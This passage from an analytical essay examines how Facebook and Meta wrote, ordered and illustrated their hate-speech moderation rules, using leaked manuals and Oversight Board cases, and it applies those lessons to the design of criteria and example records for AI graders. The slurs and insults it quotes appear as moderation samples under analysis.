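None of these changes affected the symmetry that Citron had criticised. Facebook partly addressed it in software. Its algorithms had been deleting some hate speech without human review since mid-2019. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) described an internal effort called the WoW Project, for "worst of the worst", which scored attacks by their perceived harm. "Gay people are disgusting" now ranked above "Men are pigs". Facebook classed contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity", and its algorithms stopped deleting them automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

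The written rule did not change. Facebook still classed those comments as hate speech, and users could still report them.

A later Washington Post article, which the Press Herald carried, explains what led to the project. In 2019 researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five targeted Black people, two targeted LGBTQ people, and one each targeted women, Mexicans and white people. The software was finding different material. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90 percent of the hate speech that Facebook took down consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men.

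It is unclear what period that figure covers, and the symmetrical rule was not the only cause. Facebook had also kept its algorithms from deleting many slurs, because they could not easily distinguish attacks from friendly use within a community. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Mild insults about men are common and easy to detect, so a system that treats insults about every group equally will mostly delete those.

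The researchers had proposed a stronger change, in which software would automatically remove only attacks on Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Direct threats of violence would still be removed for everyone. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy, and other leaders rejected this in February 2020. Facebook said it objected because the software would have stopped removing, for example, statements that women are inferior. That is a real drawback, and the researchers hoped to add more groups later. A document prepared for Kaplan also mentioned possible resistance from "conservative partners". The executives approved the part of the plan that reduced deletions and rejected most of the rest.

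### The January 2025 rewrite

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and cut much of it. Kaplan, by then global policy chief, said the company's systems had become too complicated to enforce and that Meta was removing restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress.

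Meta removed its published bans on denying that a group exists, calling transgender people "it", comparing women to household objects, and using expressions of hate such as "I despise". It took comparisons to filth and faeces, and accusations of lesser crimes such as theft, out of Tier 1. It also added permissions, and Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, highlights one that allows allegations of mental illness "when based on gender or sexual orientation".

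Reviewers received training material with sample posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) published many of these samples, and some look odd side by side.

| Marked "Allow" | Marked "Remove" | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mexican immigrants are trash!" | "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" | Immigrants have only Tier 1 protection |
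| "Trans people are mentally ill" | "Lesbians are so stupid" | The new permission covers mental illness but not stupidity |
| "Migrants are no better than vomit" | "Muslims make me want to throw up" | The ban on saying that a group causes sickness, or the weaker protection of migrants |
| "Japanese are all Yakuza" | "Black people are all drug dealers" | None in the published rule |

The first pair follows the 2017 combination rule in a new form. Mexicans are protected by national origin in both tiers, but the word "immigrants" appears to reduce the whole phrase to the weaker level of protection. With three levels of protection instead of two, the AND rule gives a group the protection of its least protected descriptor. The third pair changes both the target and the wording, so a reviewer cannot tell which change mattered. The fourth looks like a plain inconsistency, since both posts accuse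 an entire protected group of crime.

Reporters could misread the new rules too. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth". That fits the deletion from Tier 1, but Tier 2, which covers ethnicity, still included insults about dirtiness, and the leaked example about Hispanics was marked "Remove". At least one example in the material was wrong. It allowed an insulting comment about a transgender person beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl, but Meta told The Intercept after publication that it had meant the example to show a forbidden post.

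Klonick told The Intercept that it was "a farce and a lie" to call the new rules more neutral than the old ones. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had often criticised Meta for removing too much, but considered these changes political. The wording of the rules partly supports them. Under the 2017 rule, swapping one race for another, or one sexual orientation for another, did not change the answer. The new rules permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, but on no other trait. Meta would reply that it loosened the rules where political argument is most intense, but in giving that reason it would be admitting that the rules treat traits differently.

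The Oversight Board's decision *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (April 2025) faulted Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for publishing nothing about any earlier study of their effect on human rights. The Board told Meta to find out how the changes might harm immigrants, refugees and asylum seekers, and to report every six months.

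In a second April decision, on two videos about transgender people, the Oversight Board credited Meta's rewrite with making public some exceptions that had previously existed only in the internal guidance. These exceptions let users call for excluding people from bathrooms and sports by gender. The Board also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from the policy, according to The Advocate's *Meta Oversight Board rules anti-transgender videos don't violate hate speech rules*. The policy still contained the word in October 2026.

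### All refugees or some

Quasi-protected groups are covered only by Tier 1, which exempts attacks on less than half of a group, so whether a post about them is removed now often depends on how many people it describes. Meta's internal guidance sets the line at 50 percent. Reviewers remove a post that says "most" migrants are rapists, but leave it up if it says "some" or if the number is unclear.

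Ordinary sentences about groups rarely specify how many members they cover. "Dogs bite" is true although most dogs don't, and nobody who says it has a percentage in mind. "Immigrants are rapists" has the same form. The Board's April 2025 decision on migration concerned a German post which said that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left the post up because it was unclear whether the phrase meant all, most or some migrants. The majority of the Board read it as a claim about immigrants in general and recommended reversing the default, so that Meta would remove a Tier 1 attack unless the writer clearly limited it to a minority of the group. A writer could comply by adding the word "some". The minority of the Board thought the new default would put too great a burden on users to explain themselves.

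The reversal would make the rule easier to apply, because a reviewer can look for a qualifier. The rule would also be easy to evade, because someone can post "some immigrants are gang rapists" to much the same effect.

A harder version of this question arose in September 2026, over a video a Facebook user had posted of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In the video, apparently made with AI, she seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) defends leaving the video up on the grounds that it made a claim about "some refugees" and did not equate all or most of them with criminals. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the majority found that the video accused all refugees, as a group, of serious crime and ordered its removal.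 A minority thought that the real target was the politician's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved a higher threshold.

Meta's reading is stronger than the outcome suggests. The sentence also accuses white people, in the same form, and hardly anyone would take it to mean that most white people are rapists. But the line about white people is there to make the councillor look absurd, while the line about refugees repeats an accusation that many viewers already believe. The Board's majority may well be right about how those viewers will interpret it, but a 50 percent threshold doesn't help a reviewer make that judgement.

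### Listing the combinations before release

Somebody at Facebook could have written out all 48 mixed pairs of traits on one sheet of paper, including "Black children", "disabled teenagers" and "Jewish shopkeepers". People who write grading criteria for an AI model can do the same with any rule that has more than one condition. They can list the features the rule mentions, add a few it ignores, write down what the rule requires for every combination, and show the list to somebody who didn't help draft it.

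Suppose a criterion reads "an answer that gives a drug dose includes an overdose warning, unless the user asked for fiction". It has two features, the dose and the fiction. Adding a third, whether the user claims to be under 18, gives eight combinations. Most are unremarkable, but in one, a user who says they are fourteen asks for a story in which a character takes an exact dose of a painkiller, and the criterion requires no warning. The writer may accept this or add a condition, but should decide before a model has trained on several thousand marks that reward leaving the warning out.

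Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs, and checking the pairs would have been enough to find every example on Facebook's slide. It also helps to test examples that differ in only one way. Comparing "Migrants are no better than vomit" with "Muslims are no better than vomit" would have shown Meta's reviewers whether the target mattered.

A list is useless if nobody acts on it. Facebook expected its rule's answer about black children to surprise reviewers, so it put the question on a training slide. It taught them the answer anyway, and changed the rule only after ProPublica published the slide.

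## Ordering the questions and deciding what to escalate

A reviewer with ten seconds per post has no time to consult a list of combinations, even though such a list can give the right answer for every case. Reviewers instead ask questions in order and stop at the first answer that decides the case. Vice's *The Impossible Job*, which draws on training documents and interviews from 2018, reports that Facebook wanted every post to go through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions to decide whether it stayed up. Somebody has to choose what the reviewer may look at, which question comes first, and who answers the questions the reviewer cannot.

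### What the 2012 manual let reviewers consider

Abuse Standards 6.2, the manual for oDesk's freelance reviewers, gave extensive guidance on which content was "relevant" to a report. A picture of a swastika, for example, was a violation in itself unless the caption or other relevant content suggested that the user was not promoting it. Klonick compares the guidance on relevance to the rules of evidence, which keep out information that might exploit a judge's biases.

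Meta later told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user meant, because guessing introduces bias and is hard to do consistently at scale. Its policy on dangerous people and groups required users to make their intent clear, and reviewers removed posts whose intent was unclear. A moderator whom Vice calls Marcus compared the job to sitting in a glass box, cut off from the events the posts were about.

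The 2012 manual listed outright bans in nine categories: sex and nudity, illegal drug use, theft and vandalism, hate content, graphic content, international compliance, self-harm, bullying, and credible threats. Social Media Collective pointed out that the international compliance category mostly concerned Turkish objections to Kurdish separatism. The categories overlap. For example, a swastika sprayed on a synagogue is both hate content and vandalism.

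A chart then gave the rule for each type of attack on four types of target: ordinary people, public figures, police officers and heads of state. An empty threat against Paul McCartney could stay up, but reviewers had to remove the same threat against Barack Obama. Even a negative reference to a police officer was a violation, which, taken literally, covers a complaint about a rude traffic officer. This rule may be one of the errors that Willner saw in oDesk's version. Whoever the target was, reviewers had to escalate every credible threat and treat any attack on someone for being a victim of sexual assault as a violation.

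Facebook continued to distinguish between types of people. In 2017 heads of state were still in a protected category, according to International Business Times' *Facebook does not delete videos of death, abuse and self-harm*. Meta's bullying rules still allow harsher comments about public figures than about private individuals. With the chart, reviewers don't have to decide how much abuse a particular person should have to tolerate, but they need to know who the person is, which is harder with a village councillor than with McCartney.

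### Choosing a label

When a post breaks several rules, the reviewer has to pick one as the reason for removing it. Moderators told Vice that they chose by following a hierarchy of policies, and that this slowed them down. Marcus said that colleagues could argue for days over the correct reason for deleting a post that used an antisemitic slur about Ivanka Trump's husband, even though the slur was grounds for deletion whichever reason they chose. Facebook began recording reasons only in 2017, to learn which kinds of violation were increasing, which a count of deletions alone cannot show.

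The label also affects the user. Meta told the Oversight Board that when a post breaks several rules, it enforces the most severe one. A label under the dangerous-organisations policy can add a severe strike to the ordinary one, and the user may temporarily lose the ability to advertise or livestream.

### When the order changes the answer

Under Facebook's 2018 guidance on edited photographs, reviewers normally removed a close-up of an anus but generally allowed it if somebody had pasted it onto a public figure's face. This exception did not cover sexual activity, so a training questionnaire allowed such pictures of Taylor Swift and Donald Trump but not one of Kim Jong Un that included a sex toy. A reviewer who asks about sexual activity first will remove the picture of Kim, but one who first asks whether the target is a public figure, and stops at "yes", will leave it up.

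Swapping two neighbouring questions changes the result only when a post meets both conditions and those conditions lead to different actions. Under the 2017 rule on protected groups, a single unprotected descriptor always meant "leave up", so reviewers could check the descriptors in any order.

In May 2021 a regional news outlet in Colombia shared a 22-second video of protesters chanting at President Iván Duque. One line of the chant contained a homophobic word on Facebook's list of slurs. Facebook's explanation in the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* amounts to four questions:

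1. Does the post contain a listed slur? If not, go on to the other rules.
2. Is the user clearly condemning or discussing the slur, raising awareness of it, or using it self-referentially or in an empowering way? If so, leave the post up.
3. Does the reviewer want the content policy team to see the post? If not, remove it.
4. For the policy team only: does the public interest outweigh the risk of harm? If so, leave the post up. If not, remove it.

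The video contains a listed slur, so the reviewer goes on to the second question. The protesters used the word as an insult, and the accompanying text praised them, so no exception applies. Facebook had no exception for slurs against politicians, so it makes no difference that the target was a president. Facebook's reviewers looked at the video twice and did not escalate it, so the company removed it without reaching the fourth question, the newsworthiness allowance. The Board decided that Facebook should have used the allowance to keep the video up. Facebook told the Board that the public interest did not outweigh the harm, so the policy team might have removed the video even if the reviewers had escalated it.

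Reviewers can't tell from the third question what to look for. The Board asked Facebook to develop clear criteria for escalating such posts, including posts that show large political protests. A reviewer can answer "Does the video show a large political protest?" in seconds. If reviewers asked this after the second question instead of at the start, they would send the policy team only the protest videos they were about to remove, rather than every protest video.

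### Early answers that hide later questions

A wrong answer near the start can keep a reviewer from reaching the question that matters. In December 2021 a Croatian page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*, in which rats overrun the city of Knin until a piper leads them away into a tractor. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled went by tractor. The Oversight Board found in *Knin cartoon* that viewers clearly understood the rats to be Serbs.

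Meta's internal guidance prohibited comparing a protected group to vermin, but about 40 decisions by Croatian-speaking reviewers found no violation, apparently because the video never named Serbs. If the video did not attack a protected group, the rats in it were irrelevant. Carelessness does not fully explain these decisions, since Meta's own policy staff first decided that the video broke only the spirit of the rule and later concluded that it also broke the letter.

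Facebook sometimes taught reviewers to stop before working through every question. In a training manual from May 2018, it told them to leave up a drawing that called transgender and other identities mental disorders, because the image did not depict a person. The company later told moderators to ban the drawing as a statement of inferiority.

### Rules available only on escalation

The 2012 manual told reviewers to escalate topics including child nudity, credible threats, self-harm, poaching of endangered animals, Holocaust denial, maps of Kurdistan and attacks on Atatürk. Some of these involved a person in danger, and others involved trouble with a government. Reviewers could usually recognise these topics without deciding whether a case was difficult.

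Meta now also has rules, such as the one on mass harassment, that only specialist teams can enforce, "on escalation". Front-line reviewers and software enforce the other rules "at scale". Meta explained the mass harassment rule after the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) overturned its decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis against Black people.

According to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026), the specialists remove mass harassment sent to anyone's inbox or profile if the messages break the bullying rules for private individuals, or if they are objectionable and based on a protected characteristic. The specialists may also act against mass harassment anywhere on the platform if the target is at heightened risk of offline harm, as a human rights defender might be. They can therefore give a public figure the protection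 of a private individual, whereas front-line reviewers must apply the public-figure rules.

Some decisions are left to specialists mainly because reviewers can lack the context to make them. A reviewer who sees one comment saying "nobody likes your voice" under a singer's post may not know that 3,000 similar comments arrived in the same hour. A rule against campaigns is also open to abuse, since a group could try to silence a critic by reporting the critic's supporters as a campaign. Meta says it keeps the newsworthiness allowance with specialised teams because the decision is subjective and it wants to reduce bias. But the volume of posts limits how much can be escalated. Facebook's reviewers were handling more than ten million posts a week in 2018, so escalating just 1 percent would have sent more than 100,000 a week to specialists.

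These are good reasons to leave the final decision to specialists, but specialists can only decide the cases that reach them. Meta forbids users to reveal the identity of a prisoner of war, but enforces this rule only when a post is escalated. The Oversight Board's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* explains that such posts must reach the specialists by another route, such as press coverage or one of Meta's "trusted partners".

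In August 2023, a Facebook user posted a video in which fighters from the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, showed a captive's face. Three users reported it. Meta's software gave the reports low priority and closed them after 48 hours without human review. About two months after the video was posted, the Board raised the case with Meta. Meta then removed the video because it had designated the group a dangerous organisation. If the captors had belonged to an army that Meta had not designated, even a front-line reviewer who watched the video could not have removed it for exposing a prisoner.

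The newsworthiness allowance has the same weakness. The 2012 manual made no exception for news in its rules on graphic material. A decade later Meta had an exception but used it only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *India sexual harassment video* (2023). For graphic violence, the Oversight Board (2022) counted 17 uses in the year to March 2022, while Meta had removed 90.7 million items under that policy in the first nine months of 2021. Nobody knows how many of those items were newsworthy, and the allowance is meant to be rare. But if one in a million qualified, Meta should have used the allowance about 90 times in those nine months.

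Meta encourages reviewers to escalate when in doubt, and to escalate "trending" content. Users reported the Knin cartoon 397 times and viewed it more than 380,000 times, yet no reviewer escalated it. Meta had not given reviewers a clear threshold for "trending", and after enough decisions of "no violation" its software began to close new reports automatically. Telling reviewers to escalate when in doubt doesn't help when they are confident and wrong. Klonick describes another safeguard, in which Facebook often gave the same post to several front-line reviewers and sent it to a supervisor if they disagreed. This didn't help in the Knin case because the reviewers all agreed.

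### Gates and "cannot tell" in AI grading

An AI developer might have a grader apply six medical safety criteria only if the answer to "Did the user ask for medical advice?" is "yes". Suppose a user writes that their father has been slurring his words since lunch, and asks for a funny text about it to send to their sister. The grader may answer "no" because the user asked for a joke, and skip all six criteria, including one on recognising the signs of a stroke. "Does the conversation mention a symptom?" would be a safer gating question.

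The developer could also have the grader answer every question, even when its answer to the gate question is "no". Facebook's reviewers had to stop early because they had little time, but a model can easily answer six more questions, and ordinary software can combine the results. The developer can then look for conversations where the grader answered "no" to the gate question but marked a failure on a later criterion. Some of these failures will be irrelevant, and others will show that the gate is wrong.

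Graders also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Meta often gave reviewers a default decision instead. Unclear intent led to removal under the dangerous-organisations policy, while posts stayed up if the proportion of migrants was unclear. A default always produces a decision, but it hides how often the reviewer was guessing.

Defaults cause a further problem if the developer trains a model on the marks. Counting "cannot tell" as a pass rewards the model for claims that nobody can check, such as a confident citation of an obscure court case, while counting it as a fail penalizes correct answers on obscure subjects. The developer should leave answers marked "cannot tell" out of training until someone has resolved them.

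The grader should also give the reason it cannot tell, because the reason determines what to do next. A missing fact calls for a search or an expert, and a long technical argument may call for a stronger model. If the criterion has two plausible readings, the developer should send it back to the person who wrote it, since a stronger model might just pick one.

If only the second grader may apply an exception, the first grader needs a question that identifies cases where it might apply. For example, the second grader might be allowed to excuse a missing overdose warning when the user is a nurse. The first grader then has to report whether the user claims to be a nurse, or the case will fail before the second grader sees it.

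None of this catches a grader that is confidently wrong, so the developer also needs to check a random sample of confident marks. A 1 percent sample would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40 Knin decisions. But a model grader may repeat the same mistake across 5,000 answers, and a 1 percent sample would include about 50 of them. People should read at least some of the sample, because a stronger model could misread the criterion the same way the grader did, just as Meta's policy staff at first repeated the moderators' mistake on the Knin cartoon.

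## Adding worked examples and deciding what authority they have

Facebook's one-page list of 2008 consisted mostly of examples of what to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Dave Willner complained that it gave no reasons, so a moderator who came across a photo of Mussolini had to guess whether to delete it. Willner's rules added general terms, but reviewers then had to match terms like "credible" or "promoting" to actual posts. A worked example, meaning a sample post printed with its correct answer, often helps them do this faster than another paragraph of definition.

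### Examples beneath the rules

The leaked manuals of 2012 put examples underneath the rules. Abuse Standards 6.2 introduced a "fresh policy" on sexually explicit language and solicitation with thirteen samples to remove or keep up, as Klonick describes. Version 6.1 had a whole page of sample pictures showing what did and didn't violate the bans on nudity, cartoon bestiality, graphic violence, animal abuse and edited photographs.

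By 2017, some examples came with a reason. Facebook banned calls to send anyone to a concentration camp, but the training documents that Angwin and Grassegger obtained allowed "Nazis should be sent to a concentration camp" because Nazis are themselves a hate group. A reviewer who knows this reason can allow the same sentence about the Ku Klux Klan, if Facebook lists it as a hate group, and remove one about bankers. Without the reason, the reviewer might think the exception covered only Nazis, or anybody widely disliked.

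A pair of examples can also show the reason for a decision. When Facebook published its detailed guidelines in April 2018, Bickert (2018) explained in *Hard Questions* that people could use a racial slur about themselves as a form of empowerment but could not use the same slur to attack someone. The two examples differ only in how the slur is used, so the use must decide the case.

The Known Questions, Facebook's supplement on how to read its internal rules in particular cases, had the force of a rule in practice. An entry could change what reviewers removed without any change to the rule it interpreted. In a 2021 reply to the Oversight Board, Facebook described the Known Questions and the Implementation Standards as internal guidance for moderators.

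### How one candidate's post changed the exclusion rule

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then running for president, posted a video calling for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. Facebook forbade "calls for exclusion" of a protected group, and the documents Angwin and Grassegger saw indicate that Trump's posts about the proposal broke that rule.

A Washington Post investigation, republished as NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020), reconstructs the argument inside the company. Employees denounced the video at a company-wide meeting. According to three former employees, senior leaders and policy experts also considered it hate speech, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wanted it removed. Monika Bickert drafted a document with four options:

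1. Remove the video as hate speech.
2. Make a one-time exception for it.
3. Create a broad exemption for political discourse.
4. Weaken the rules for everyone, which would also allow comments such as "No blacks allowed" and "Get the gays out of San Francisco".

Bickert noted the public relations risks of each option. An exemption for politics could bring a flood of hateful "copycat" comments, and lower standards for everyone would lead people to ask whether Facebook would have given Hitler a platform. A spokesman later said that nobody had seriously considered the fourth option, and Bickert said she did not recall the document.

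The first two options would have settled what to do with the video without changing the rule. The other two would also have determined how future posts were handled. Joel Kaplan and others talked Zuckerberg out of removing the video, and the executives chose a weaker form of the third option. They would consider newsworthiness when political speech broke the rules, but they did not write this into the policies. It still guided individual decisions for several years. This is a poor way to set a precedent, because reviewers cannot look it up and nobody can check whether later decisions followed it.

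Facebook announced a newsworthiness exception in October 2016. Fortune (2016) noted that it was unclear how the company would decide what was newsworthy, and relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some reviewers had threatened to quit over Trump's posts. Facebook's spokesman traced the exception to a different case, the removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Both cases may have contributed. In the summer of 2019, according to NDTV, some people inside the company were still unsure how far the exception extended.

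In 2017 the Known Questions gave reviewers another reason to leave such posts up. The New Yorker found an entry that allowed calls to keep a protected group out of a country or continent. Its three examples were a ban on Syrians coming to Germany, a complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States, and a wall to keep Mexicans out. The last two closely followed Trump's words.

This permission matched none of Bickert's four options. It covered every user, whether or not the post was newsworthy, but it allowed only one form of attack, and only about entry to a country. "No blacks allowed" on a shop door would still have broken the rule. So would "Get the gays out of San Francisco", because San Francisco is not a country and the people targeted already live there.

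In 2020, Bickert gave The Washington Post another reason for the same result, bringing the total to at least three. She said that executives had understood Trump to be proposing an immigration policy in a newsworthy debate, not speaking about all Muslims. The reasons all support the same decision about the video, but they would lead to different decisions about other posts, as two invented cases show.

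| Reason for leaving the video up | An unknown user posts the same demand | A candidate demands that restaurants refuse Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Political speech can be newsworthy | Probably remove | Possibly leave up |
| The post proposes an immigration policy in a newsworthy debate | Unclear | Probably remove |
| The post calls for keeping a group out of a country | Leave up | Remove |

The Known Questions entry is the easiest of the three for a reviewer to apply, and it treats unknown users and presidential candidates alike. But its three examples concern only nationality or religion, while its general wording covers every protected characteristic. A post saying that Germany should admit no Black people meets the stated condition, although none of the examples concerns race. A reviewer who treats the examples as illustrations will leave the post up, and one who treats them as limits will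 remove it. Facebook could have prevented this disagreement by saying whether the examples were meant to limit the rule or illustrate it.

### Why rulebook examples are not case law

A system that decides new posts by comparing them with old ones resembles case law, in which courts treat earlier decisions as a source of law. In Klonick's account, moderators act much like judges. They decide which facts are relevant, reason from examples and analogies, and apply tests with several factors, such as the four details of a credible threat. She also compares the move away from "Feel bad? Take it down" to the history of obscenity law. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court wrote of obscenity, "I know it when I see it", and by 1973 the Court had developed a three-part test.

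Klonick supports the comparison with experiments by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave people legal problems designed to trigger political bias. Judges largely agreed with one another whatever their politics, lawyers less so, and law students and the public tended to follow their own views. She concludes that training can teach people to apply rules neutrally. The experiments show that professional judgement exists, but judges acquire it over decades and have much more time for each case than a moderator who decides one every ten seconds.

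Klonick limits the analogy. She writes that moderators, unlike judges in a common-law country, "are not expected to reason directly from prior content decisions". Past decisions influence the people who write the rulebook, and moderators see only the examples those people select. The drafters therefore decide which cases count, whereas in common law, courts and lawyers argue over that choice in public.

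In court, lawyers for each side argue about which earlier cases apply, and the judge publishes reasons for the decision. A later judge can follow that decision or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that matters under those reasons. A higher court can overrule it.

Front-line moderation has had little of this. In a 2023 case about posts on abortion that used violent words rhetorically, six of the seven human moderators made the wrong decision, Gizmodo reported, and Meta had no record of their reasons. If those decisions had counted as precedents, the next reviewer would have had six wrong decisions to follow and no reasons to evaluate them by. The roughly 40 mistaken decisions on the Knin cartoon would have been even worse precedents. Facebook was probably right not to let reviewers treat one another's decisions as authority.

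Users had little chance to argue either. Angwin and Grassegger found in 2017 that Facebook usually didn't tell people which rule they had broken, and that it allowed appeals only over whole profiles, groups and pages. Press coverage got some decisions reversed. Facebook reversed its decision on the napalm photograph after Norway's leading newspaper printed an open letter to Zuckerberg. By then, Klonick estimates, it had probably deleted the photograph thousands of times. Facebook also locked out Leslie Mac, an activist in Michigan, over a post about white people's silence on racism, then apologised and restored her account after TechCrunch wrote about it. "If you get publicity, they clean it right up," she said. Restoring her account didn't help people who had been locked out over similar posts but knew no journalists.

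Willner defended the different approach by pointing to the volume of decisions. He told Angwin and Grassegger that, with many millions of decisions a day, moderation is "more utilitarian than we are used to in our justice system". A platform cannot explain every deletion in writing, but it could give its reasons for the few dozen cases it prints in its guidance, where one paragraph would serve thousands of reviewers.

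### Precedent at the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has most of what front-line review lacks. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a panel of five members receives a statement from the user and a rationale from Meta, and may ask outside experts for advice. Its written decision must include reasons and any dissenting views. The whole Board sees the draft and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote. However, the panel deliberates in private, and the Board doesn't name the panel's members. A case can also go ahead without a statement from the user, so it may be decided without anyone having argued the user's side.

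An Oversight Board decision has more authority over the post it reviewed than over other copies of that post. The Board's charter (2023) makes the decision binding on Meta for the reviewed post. According to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), the company acts on that post within seven days and then turns to "identical content with parallel context". For these other copies, the charter requires Meta only to analyse whether applying the decision is technically and operationally feasible, but Meta now promises to apply the decision when it is feasible.

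The Colombian protest video shows how narrow this is. If a second news page had posted the same 22 seconds with similar praise for the protesters, the Board's decision should have restored that copy too. If somebody had posted the clip to mock gay people, the context would not have been parallel. A video of the same chant filmed from the other side of the street would not be identical content. The Board's reasoning applies to it just as well, but reviewers will change how they treat it only if Meta changes their guidance, which the Board can only recommend.

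Legal scholars therefore disagree about whether "court" is the right word. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one", because the Board has no formal legal authority and exists at Meta's whim. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, reject the comparison with domestic courts and compare the Board to international human rights tribunals instead. Their comparison fits the Colombian example better, because such a tribunal can find that a country has violated somebody's rights but usually has to rely on that country to change its own laws.

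Under the charter, the Oversight Board's earlier decisions have "precedential value" for its later cases. Members should regard them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar, but are not bound to follow them. A decision can therefore lose force when Meta rewrites a policy, as it did with its hate speech policy in January 2025. Under the Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), staff preparing a shortlist of cases note any earlier decisions that set a precedent and any changes to Meta's policies since the company acted on the post.

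The Board needs such a practice because the membership of its panels changes from case to case. Suppose a Board of twenty members is split eleven to nine on how to read ambiguous insults. If five members are drawn at random, the smaller side will have a majority on the panel about 40 percent of the time. Respect for earlier decisions and review by the full Board both reduce the risk that a decision depends on which members are drawn.

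It is harder to say whether the Board follows its precedents in practice. Its decisions on the German migration post in 2025 and the Scottish councillor video in 2026 are consistent, since both majorities read an ambiguous phrase as an attack on a whole group. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, accuses the Board of a "limited and inconsistent view of free expression", but this is mainly a complaint about how much speech the Board protects. The Board could follow its precedents and still protect less speech than Cato wants. A fair test would check, for pairs of similar cases, whether the later decision followed the earlier one or explained the difference.

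### Testing whether past cases improve decisions

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether people and language models decide more accurately with past cases than with written rules. They asked 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. One group of these raters had seen toxic posts but not been targeted by them, and the other had both seen them and been targeted. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the decision already on record for that community or group.

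With the case method, software retrieved the fifteen past cases whose text was closest in meaning to the new case. The participant or model then marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the recorded answers for the precedents determined the decision. For example, one comment in the study invited readers to a chat server for a Roblox game. A participant would probably mark similar invitations as precedents and a discussion of the game itself as not applicable. If moderators had removed those invitations, the decision would be to remove the new comment too.

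The table shows how much more accurate this was than using the rules, in percentage points.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, not been targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

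The gains depended on making the precedents binding. After marking which of fifteen relevant cases applied, the human participants also made a decision of their own, which could depart from the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people working from the rules. The exception was AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. Free decisions there were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that the case method may have helped less in this group because the community tolerates ambiguous posts, but they did not have enough data to test this.

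They did not test models deciding freely, because fifteen cases would not fit in their prompts. Current models could read all fifteen at once, so a developer could now run that comparison cheaply.

The study does not show that cases are better than a detailed rulebook. The Reddit participants had their community's existing guidelines, which are closer to Facebook's public rules than to its internal guidance. The study had only about a dozen participants per community, and the result for the Coronavirus group was barely statistically significant. The scoring also favours precedents, because the researchers took both the past cases and the correct answers from the same record. If moderators have been consistently wrong, the method will repeat their mistake and still score as highly accurate. For example, it would have deleted the napalm photograph every time before the Norwegian newspaper intervened.

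Retrieval by similar meaning can also match cases whose correct answers are opposite. Bickert's two uses of a slur might differ by only a few words, so the software would rank them as very similar. The person or model marking the precedents has to notice the difference, and a label of only "keep" or "remove" on the earlier case doesn't show them what to look for.

### Recording an example in a grading guide

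An AI developer can record the missing information when it writes each example for its graders. Meta's later rules for chatbots paired sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable replies, which covers the facts and the answer. A grader also needs the reason that decided the case, the nearest case with the opposite answer, and a date. For the criterion "the answer does not reveal where a private person lives", an entry could look like this:

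| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | A user wants a former landlord's home address in order to sue for a deposit. The answer explains how to hire someone to deliver court papers, and gives no address. |
| Answer | Meets the criterion |
| Deciding reason | The answer discloses nothing about where the landlord lives. The user's purpose makes no difference. |
| Nearest case with the opposite answer | The same, except that the answer also names the landlord's street. This fails, because a street is enough to find someone. |
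| Date | 3 December 2026, checked against version 4 of the criterion |

Without the last three fields, a grader might conclude that the answer passed because the user had a good reason to ask. It could then pass an answer that gives a full address to someone who claims to be a process server. The opposite case rules out that interpretation and settles whether a street without a house number counts. The two cases should differ in only one fact. If the second user were also angry and threatening, the grader could not tell whether the street name or the threat had caused the failure.

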